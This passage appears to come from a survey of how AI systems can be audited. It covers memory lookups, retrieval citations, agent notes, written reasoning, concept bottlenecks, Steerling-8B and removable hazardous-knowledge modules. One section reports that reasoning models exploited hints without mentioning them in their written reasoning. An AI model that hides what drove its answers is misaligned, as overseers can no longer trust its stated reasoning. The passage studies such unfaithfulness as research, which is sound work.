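$D$ = 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14 and $S$ = 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74. An auditor who only deleted the note would conclude that it hardly mattered, since the assistant still answers "$20,000" without it. The swap shows that the note's content can override what the model learned in training. In the original run, either the note or the weights would have been enough to produce "$20,000", so the two tests don't show which one did. The result would be clearer for a private fact, such as the repayment date one customer agreed last week. Deleting that note should reduce the probability of the right date to about the level of a guess.

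The table includes the unrelated note because any extra text can interfere with a model's recall of what it learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes earlier tests on six language models in which an irrelevant passage made the models disregard a correct trained answer in over 60% of cases.

A failed swap can also be misleading, because the model may ignore a changed note that conflicts with what it learned, even though it would have relied on the true one. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing invented facts, since the weights contain nothing about them.

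### Memories inside the network

In 2014, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it could read and write. The memory is a matrix with rows $M_i$. To read it, the network gives every row a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and receives the blend

$$r = \sum_i w_i M_i.$$

The network writes to memory by using similar weights to erase part of each row and add new content. The differentiable neural computer of 2016 also recorded the order in which it wrote to the rows. Researchers tested these networks mostly on small tasks, such as copying sequences or finding routes on a transport map.

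An auditor could log every read weight in such a network, but a row with a small weight can still contribute most of the result. Suppose three rows hold the numbers 1, 1 and 20, and the network reads them with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last row has the smallest weight but contributes 2 of the 2.9 total.

Engram's reads are easier to log, because they depend only on the text, but their effect depends on the gate. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Engram, the module joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e$ and computes a key $k = W_K e$ and a value $v = W_V e$. With $h$ as the hidden state and $d$ as its length, the gate is

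$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Apart from some learned factors, RMSNorm rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$, so the expression in brackets equals $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $k$. If $d$ is 2,500, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.92 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.08. A small change in the hidden state can therefore decide whether the same rows matter.

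The module adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state. Because $v$ is a linear function of the rows, an auditor can split this output exactly into one term per row:

$$\alpha v = \sum_j \alpha\, W_j e_j,$$

where $W_j$ is the part of $W_V$ that multiplies row $j$. As with the ledger in SA-MoE, a row's term can differ from the effect of deleting the row, since all the rows together determine the gate. The split also depends on the version of the design. According to *Let the Gate Decide*, DeepSeek's current model adds the gated value directly, while Qwen's passes it through a convolution that combines values from several positions. What Qwen's module adds at one token can therefore include rows it read three, six or nine tokens earlier.

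Cheng and colleagues published pictures of gates opening at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". The pictures are weak evidence about the gates in general, because the researchers chose to show the gates that best matched such phrases. Their model has eight gates per token, and not all of them showed an interpretable pattern.

Cheng and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from setting the memory's output to zero in a trained model with 27 billion parameters. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They warn that the later layers had never run without the memory in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. The reading comprehension scores make a general breakdown unlikely.

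A model might also learn these facts without a table. A comparison model of the same size, trained without Engram, scored only 3.4 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Engram also improved results on a set of reasoning tasks by 5.0 points, so the table does more than store facts.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested individual facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar memory. They taught the model 2,000 false facts by changing what it retrieved for short token sequences that end with a subject's name, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The model then preferred the new answer to the old one on 5,850 of 6,000 test prompts.

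They next disabled the changes belonging to the fact in question, an average of 4.7 per fact, and 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts failed. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen changes belonging to other facts made none fail. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a change has no effect unless its token sequence occurs in the text, and most of the randomly chosen sequences probably did not. With the fact's own changes disabled, 622 prompts still favoured the new answer. The model had already preferred the "new" answer on about 10% of prompts, roughly 640, before any editing, so in most of these cases the rest of the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

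This is good evidence that the added content produced the new answers, but it does not show where the model kept the original facts, because the old rows remained active throughout.

The experiment also shows that an entry can affect more than one fact. *User as Engram* (2026) points out that editing a row changes the model only where the text triggers a lookup of that row, but unrelated texts can trigger the same lookup. Of 17,534 prompts about other facts that the model had answered correctly, it got 567 wrong after the editing. In about 80% of these failures, the prompt had triggered only changes made for other facts. Cai and colleagues stored their changes by exact token sequence, outside the model's hashed tables. Editing the rows themselves would also affect every other sequence that shares them.

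### Retrieved passages and their citations

Companies that want a model to answer from company documents usually add a search program that finds passages related to the question and places them in the prompt. The model then cites the passages by number. A correct citation, one whose passage supports the sentence, can still be unfaithful if the model produced the answer from what it learned in training and attached a plausible source.

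*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested this by adding a statement the model had made to randomly chosen documents. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a similar test with better controls on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model first answered questions using five passages. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again with the original source still in the prompt.

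In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the rate is zero by design, because the prompt is identical to the first one and the model's output does not vary between runs. In another version of the test, the researchers altered passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the added words and 79–90% of the time with them.

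Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None showed a clear improvement in its citations, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

These figures measure how citations respond when the passages are changed, not the share of citations that are unfaithful. A citation that stays the same may still be unfaithful, since the model could have recalled the answer and then picked the most suitable article. A citation that moves also does not prove that the model ignored the altered passage, because that passage now contains part of the answer. Finding out whether a passage was the source of an answer would require changing the fact in the passage and checking whether the answer changes.

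van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, copied activations between the runs, and measured how strongly the model favoured opening a citation over ending the sentence. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the wording of the question was the same in both runs. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also occurs in the document. The activation at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

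Strengthening the components involved by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had previously omitted, with almost no change in how often its answers were right. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model. However, the components were identified using questions with a single sentence pattern, and the result does not show that the answers came from somewhere other than the documents.

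### Documents that contradict the weights

Researchers can test whether an answer came from a document or from the model's weights by giving the model a document containing an error. If the model repeats the error, the answer came from the document, because the weights would have given a different one. Jeripity Venkata did this with 450 facts and five models, which newer versions have since replaced. When shown one sentence with a false answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these two models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

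The instructions mattered even more. All five models followed the document almost every time when told to use only it, but only 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Well-known facts were also harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer on 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of famous ones.

A retrieval log would contain the same sentence in all these conditions, so an auditor could not use it to predict which source the model would follow. The experiments also leave open what happens when the document and the weights agree, as they usually do in practice.

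Looking at which components were active may not show whether a model relied on a learned fact or on the prompt. Some researchers have identified attention heads that promote learned facts and others that promote facts from the prompt. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a 2025 study found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions does not always equal the sum of their separate effects.

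### Notes that agents keep

An AI agent that works over many sessions often keeps notes in a memory. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, designed tasks that required information the model's weights could not contain. For example, an agent agrees on a partial refund with a customer in one session and has to pay it in a later one. A program checked that the amount appeared nowhere else the agent could look. Agents without a memory failed every task of this kind, while agents with one completed 55–100% of the simplest tasks, depending on the subject and the type of memory.

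When a fact had changed between sessions, the type of memory mattered more. Agents that searched their notes by similarity completed 35–70% of these tasks, compared with 75–100% for agents whose memory overwrote the old value. In 55 cases, the similarity search returned the correct, latest value, but the agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, used it in only 30. A log would show a successful read of the right entry in all 55. The search often returned old and new values together, with nothing to indicate which was newer. The agent may have used the correct value somewhat more often than counted, because the counting program sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted. In a hand-checked sample of 100 cases, the program made seven errors, all of this kind.

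*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies the delete test to individual notes by comparing an agent's score with and without each one. Useful notes raised the score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant notes lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033. The small average for harmful notes is not very reassuring, because it could come from a few serious errors among many cases with no change.

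### Two claims of auditability by construction

Some designers argue that a well-organised memory makes a system auditable without further analysis. Two proposals from 2026 show how much such a memory can record and what it leaves out.

*The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)* (Dorsey and Huggins, 2026) describes a memory stored as a graph. Each stored experience links to the people and things involved, the time, the interaction and the source. New experiences add to the graph without overwriting anything, and recalling a memory selects part of the graph without changing it. If an internal report describes a project as a success and an outside analyst later describes it as delayed, the graph keeps both accounts.

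An auditor could see which entries the system recalled for a question and where they came from. Dorsey and Huggins also define each source's share of the recalled material, but this share does not measure how much the source contributed to the answer. Suppose the system recalls three entries from the internal report and one from the analyst, all with equal weight. The shares are 75% and 25%, yet the system might base its answer, "The project is at risk of delay", only on the analyst's entry.

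The paper acknowledges this limit, stating that "Interpretability here is structural rather than procedural", and it deliberately places no constraints on how the system interprets what it recalls. Its formula for the shares also assumes that the system has not yet merged similar entries. After a merge, the graph still lists every source, but the formula would credit each one with the merged entry's full weight. The paper is purely theoretical, with no working system or tests.

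*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a system that one scholar has used daily since May 2025. It holds summaries of about 110,000 conversation segments and a catalogue of about 163,000 files. A language model turns each question into a database query, ordinary database software runs the query, and the model then either revises the query or writes an answer. The system logs every call and keeps the original text in readable files.

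This is a better record than most memory systems provide. An auditor can rerun any query and compare a summary with the conversation it came from. But the database grows with every conversation, so an exact rerun would need a copy saved at the time of the answer. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's part of the process can vary from run to run.

Lacasse and colleagues claim more broadly that the reason for an answer is "always reconstructible from logs and queries". The logs show what the model retrieved and how, but the model may not have used it, or may already have had the answer in its weights. They also write that a wrong answer points to a bad query or a gap in the index. Mishra and Mishra's results suggest that the search may instead have returned the right entry and the model did not use it.

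The evidence for MOSS is a case study of one user, without controlled comparisons, as its designers state. Its structure would make delete-and-swap tests easy, because an auditor could change one row in a copy of the database and ask the question again. The designers do not report any such tests.

### Written reasoning

When a model reasons in text before it answers, the text acts as a memory, and its log is complete because it contains every token. The text can still omit what influenced the answer. Chang and Chang (2026) summarise two relevant experiments in *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording an AI system's reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models that had exploited a hint mentioned it less than half the time. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or corrupted the written reasoning, much like deleting or swapping a stored fact, and found that the answer could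 stay the same.

Defenders of reading a model's reasoning reply that a model doesn't need to write down an easy shortcut. If a task requires more steps than the network can complete in one pass through its layers, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later.

Cai and colleagues' results fit this reply. They asked the model questions that combined two facts, at least one of them edited. The model answered 9.5% correctly when it had to respond at once and 36.9% when it could write out its steps. They suggest that writing an intermediate result produces the token sequences that retrieve the next edited fact. But a model can write down every result it needs and still leave out why it preferred one conclusion, so the reply supports using the text to follow a calculation more than to find hidden influences.

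Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without text, by feeding the final hidden state back into the network as the next input instead of converting it into a token. Each step passes on a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. An auditor can log these vectors but cannot read them, and would again have to rely on probes and interventions.

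## Modules and concept layers with assigned meanings

A designer can decide in advance what each part of a network should mean, but researchers disagree about whether this makes the network easier to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models after training is likely to entrench bad practice, and that developers should build readable models instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. Under this rule, the lender would have to prove that no readable scoring formula predicts repayment about as well as its network.

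The forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that networks are hard to understand because what they have learned is complex. It disputes the common view that the difficulty comes from their huge blocks of trained numbers, and that developers should therefore use other components. On this view, matrix multiplication is simple, and a system with labelled parts would have to store the same complexity somewhere, where the labels might only hide it. Supporters of readable designs can reply that even a partial separation helps, for example if one part of a system predicts events and another ranks them. Researchers can test some of this dispute by checking whether a part does what its name implies.

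### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by combining small networks, called modules, into a program. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

An object detector first proposes boxes around the things in a picture. The "find" module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and "filter" keeps the probability high only for black ones. The "count" module turns each set of probabilities into a number, and "equal" compares the two numbers. If there are three dogs and two are black, the answer is "false".

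An auditor can read the program and every intermediate result, but developers typically train the modules only on whether the final answer is right. If the question is how many black dogs there are, "find" could select only the black dogs and "filter" could pass them on unchanged. The answer would still be right, so this training does not favor the intended division of work.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules do the jobs they are named for. The networks judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. The researchers supplied the correct programs, and experts marked the boxes that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The F1 score for the match between the modules' boxes and the experts' boxes could not exceed 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a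 suitable box.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | Match with intended outputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module with under 300 parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As in the row above, with each module limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

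The most accurate version had the least faithful modules. Its counting module received visual information about each box as well as the probabilities, so it could find the objects itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the counting module still produced the right number. Counting by adding up the probabilities prevents this but causes other errors, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object.

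The last row of the table addresses a side effect of attention, which mixes information about nearby words into each word's vector. One network failed to find any llamas in a sentence about llamas eating, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Hiding the other words from the module fixed this. Even the best version reached only about half of the possible score.

Subramanian and colleagues found a similar conflict in networks that answer questions about written passages. Including a module that could skip the program and answer directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but increased the error in the other modules' outputs from 6.9 to 9.5. In networks trained with example programs, also training some modules on their intended outputs cut the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers.

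Faithful modules did not consistently help with new kinds of questions. In the text task, networks trained on questions about maximums scored 32.3 on questions about minimums, and 78.3 when the researchers also supervised the modules' outputs. In the image task, the network with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best. A developer who cares only about accuracy may therefore have no reason to choose faithful modules.

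*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes mixed results from other work. In one network adapted to outline objects in images, most modules did the jobs they were named for, but one only prepared the input for others. According to the review, using simpler modules or supervising their outputs can help, but simpler modules can learn less and supervision requires extra labels.

### Leaks through named concepts

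A concept bottleneck model gives the intermediate results more support, because developers train it on labels for every concept. It has two stages, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

Here $g$ produces the concept scores and $f$ produces the answer. A score is a number with many digits, so it can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose the lender trains such a model on past decisions that depended on the applicant's town.

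| Applicant | Has missed payments | Concept score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, missed payments | Yes | 0.93 | Approve |
| Town B, missed payments | Yes | 0.91 | Reject |
| Town A, no missed payments | No | 0.09 | Approve |
| Town B, no missed payments | No | 0.07 | Reject |

The score is correct for all four applicants when rounded to 0 or 1, but its second decimal place reveals the town, and a flexible $f$ can use that digit to reproduce the discrimination. Researchers call this leakage, and it also distorts interventions. If an auditor changes the second applicant's score from 0.91 to 0.09 to simulate a clean payment record, the model approves the application, but only because 0.09 also stands for town A.

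*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". This kind of leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

One way to detect it is to compare how much the predicted and true concepts reveal about the answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the score

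$$L_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)},$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i$ is its true value, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. If the four kinds of applicant in the example are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing whether someone missed payments reveals nothing about the decision, while the full concept score reveals it completely. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

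*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two such measures to four designs, with one training run each.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

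The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if a model's answer depends on its concepts.

Leakage is also hard to estimate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on the type of classifier used to compute it, and tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

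The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$, which removes the information about the town in the lender's example. The network could still encode the town by getting some concepts wrong, but this would lower its measured concept accuracy. A second remedy is to train $f$ on the true concept values, so it never learns to use the extra digits. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a third, the information bottleneck, in which training rewards a representation for keeping all the information about a concept and penalises it for keeping anything else.

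An incomplete list of concepts reduces a model's accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that the loss can be large. Several designs therefore let information outside the listed concepts bypass the bottleneck. For the lender's claim about postcodes, however, the bypass would be an obvious way for the applicant's area to influence the prediction.

### Steerling-8B

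Guide Labs has built an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept layer and a bypass whose size the company measures. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, describes how Steerling-8B splits the final hidden state into three parts before computing the token scores:

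$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 known concepts, which the company named before training. The second part, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The discovered concepts include British spelling and broken Unicode characters, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). The remainder is $\varepsilon$.

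Because the last step is a matrix multiplication, the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat k^\top W_y + \hat u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the matrix row for that token. The first two terms divide further into one contribution per concept. In a made-up example with two-number vectors, suppose the model has to continue "The river burst its", and the row for "banks" is (1, 1).

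| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score for "banks" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "rivers": 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| A discovered concept: 0.6 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Remainder | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Whole hidden state | (3, 1) | 4.0 |

The contributions add up exactly whatever the concepts are. If the model had given "rivers" a strength of 0.1, "rivers" would have contributed 0.2 and the remainder 3.2, and the total would still have been 4.0. Renaming "rivers" to "cooking" would not have changed the total. The split is informative only if the names are accurate and the remainder is small.

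#### Training and performance

To get names for its concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the 14 million different tags into concepts. A second model used these concepts to label the training text. Each label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token. If the model gives a concept the strength $k_t$ at token $t$, the training compares the label with

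$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t),$$

which is the probability that the concept occurs at least once if the tokens are independent. Three tokens with a strength of 0.5 give 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

Other parts of the training encourage the discovered concepts to cover what the known ones miss, without duplicating the known ones. To limit leakage, the company also replaced predicted concept strengths with the true labels. It replaced all of them at the start, half later in the main training run, and none by the end of a shorter final stage. The finished model therefore learned to use its own predictions, which could again carry extra information. None of the company's four main interpretability measures tests how much a concept's strength reveals beyond its label.

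Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs reports that it averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The company describes this as within about 10% of comparable models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The 10% figure is the average gap, and OLMo 2 7B is almost 16 percentage points ahead.

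Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer to isolate its effect on performance, which comparisons between different companies' models cannot do. It concluded that the layer reduces performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. Training the largest of these models took about 1/250 of the computing power used for Steerling-8B, so applying the conclusion to larger models is an extrapolation.

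#### How much the remainder matters

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y| + |\hat u^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}.$$

Known and discovered concepts together average 87.6%, which leaves about 12% for the remainder. The 87.6% doesn't separate the two kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people defined.

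A small remainder can also change the outcome of a close case. In the earlier example, an unexplained 11 points turned a loan approval into a rejection.

In its announcement, Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the concepts' average share, because it tests the model's answers directly. But in the company's experiments with models of about 1 billion parameters, training without a remainder reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%. The concepts' share in a model trained this way is 100% by definition, even though the model was worse.

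#### The network before the concept layer

The most serious objection to calling Steerling-8B interpretable is that an ordinary transformer still computes the concept strengths. The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters and comes after everything else. In the river example, an auditor can see that "rivers" contributed 1.8 points, but not how the transformer arrived at a strength of 0.9. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model. It also acknowledges that a concept named "sports" might contain hidden information about gender. An auditor could then read the concept's contribution correctly from the sum, but its name would not fully describe what it contained.

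In a forum post about the release of *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that the training might make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong for the last step, where changing a concept's strength changes the token scores by a known amount if the remainder stays fixed. It is more convincing for the earlier layers, where other factors could determine a decision before the model expresses it through suitable concepts.

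Guide Labs offers steering as evidence that the concepts affect the model's output. To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers add the concept's direction to the hidden state in every layer from a chosen one onward. They tested 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept present | Quality |
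|---|---|---|
| No steering, before final training stage | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, before final training stage | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before final training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering introduced the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. Before the final stage, some of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the steering.

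The results show that many of the concept directions can influence the text, but not that the same concepts caused the model's ordinary answers, just as forcing a token through an expert does not show what the expert normally does. The improvement after the final stage is even weaker evidence, because that stage trained the model to activate a concept when its direction was added and to favour words typical of that concept.

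Suppressing a concept raises a similar problem. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes identifying the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppressing them. The company's method pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers the scores of words associated with it:

$$\ell_v \to \ell_v - s\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a_c[v]),$$

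where $a_c[v]$ measures how strongly concept $c$ favours word $v$, and $s$ sets the strength. Lowering those scores would make the words less likely even if the model had chosen them for some other reason. A successful suppression therefore doesn't confirm the original diagnosis.

Guide Labs announced that the model can identify the training data that drove an output, but in the technical report the company describes a search for similar passages and does not claim that those passages caused the output. Guide Labs says the public software does not directly support this search.

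### Capabilities in removable parts

Developers can also assign a meaning to part of a network by controlling which training examples change it. If the part holds a capability, removing the part should remove the capability. This tests the assigned meaning directly, although it does not explain how the part works.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method that blocks training updates from chosen data everywhere except in a designated region of the network, which the developer later deletes. In a 28-million-parameter language model, the removal mostly survived retraining on 64 examples of the deleted subject. The same retraining undid most of the effect of RMU, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject. However, gradient routing made the model worse at other text, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

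The method depends on labels, and developers can't label every dangerous passage on the web. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that, in a variant that restricts updates to the parameters themselves, unlabelled text on the target subject still mostly changed the designated parameters. Once those parameters have begun to specialise, further text on the subject tends to reinforce them.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own small modules. A layer's output is

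$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is a core network that always runs, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and the operator sets each $m_i$ to 1 or 0. Unlike an MoE layer, this has no learned router. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules and updates the core only some of the time.

The researchers compared this with the strictest alternative, training a separate model without the restricted text. They used children's stories on 48 topics and gave four of the topics their own modules. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well. With the module for stories about aliens switched on, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61. A model that had never trained on deadline stories scored about the same, 0.65, because a model that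 has learned to write stories can partly handle a topic it has never seen.

Roland and colleagues also tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, with modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. They report that removing a module still gave results close to those of training without the data on that subject. One training run replaced the five that would have been needed to train separate models.

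These methods shape a model from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved knowledge within MoE models that were already trained. They added eight experts to every MoE layer, copied from the existing experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training on hazardous text then updated only the new experts, while training on general text updated only the old ones. The router learned to send hazardous text to the new experts.

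The test of hazardous knowledge was multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%. In one version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while a general knowledge score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. The model was otherwise identical with and without the new experts, so the difference must come from them.

In a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, removing the added experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. The drop therefore depended on which experts were removed. But 64.3% is still far above guessing, so much of the knowledge was outside the removable experts. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU, a conventional unlearning method, to the remaining parameters, which lowered the score to 29.6%. The low final score thus depended on RMU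 as well as on the modular design.

The method also appeared to resist later training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the Qwen model scored 42.8% on the biology test, while a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the two versions were not tested in the same way, because Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so those experts could absorb relevant updates. The result shows that a developer can keep training a model before releasing the restricted version. Someone who downloads that version will fine-tune it without the hazardous experts, so an auditor has to do the same to test whether the knowledge would return.

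## Networks trained with sparse connections or sparse experts

Modules and concept layers depend on designers choosing the right names. Other designers leave the parts of a network unnamed and limit how much they can interact, hoping that what the network learns will be simple enough to understand. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every number in the hidden state. If each neuron has only a few connections, an auditor has far fewer connections to check.

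### Training with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI presented small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. At many points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. MoE models differ in that nearly all the weights in their experts are nonzero, even though only a few experts run.

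Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. They attached an on/off switch to every neuron, to every channel (a single number) in the attention heads' queries, keys and values, and to every point where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a component off freezes it at its average value over the training text. They then trained the switches to minimise

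$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of components left on},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The final circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted the training text about equally well. The search accepted only circuits that could do the tasks with the rest of the model frozen, so the circuits were sufficient. To test whether they were also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance. Both results come from interventions and don't rely on a language model to judge labels.

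### Two circuits read step by step

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. For example, given the text `('hello big world`, the model has to choose between `')` and `")`.

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
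2. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value from the opening mark to the last token.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

As an invented example, suppose the match between query and key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at the three later tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 0.98$. If the value for a single quotation mark is −1 and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head writes −0.98 at the last token, and the model chooses `')`.

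The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The others may matter for other text. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's components had a single meaning across the training data.

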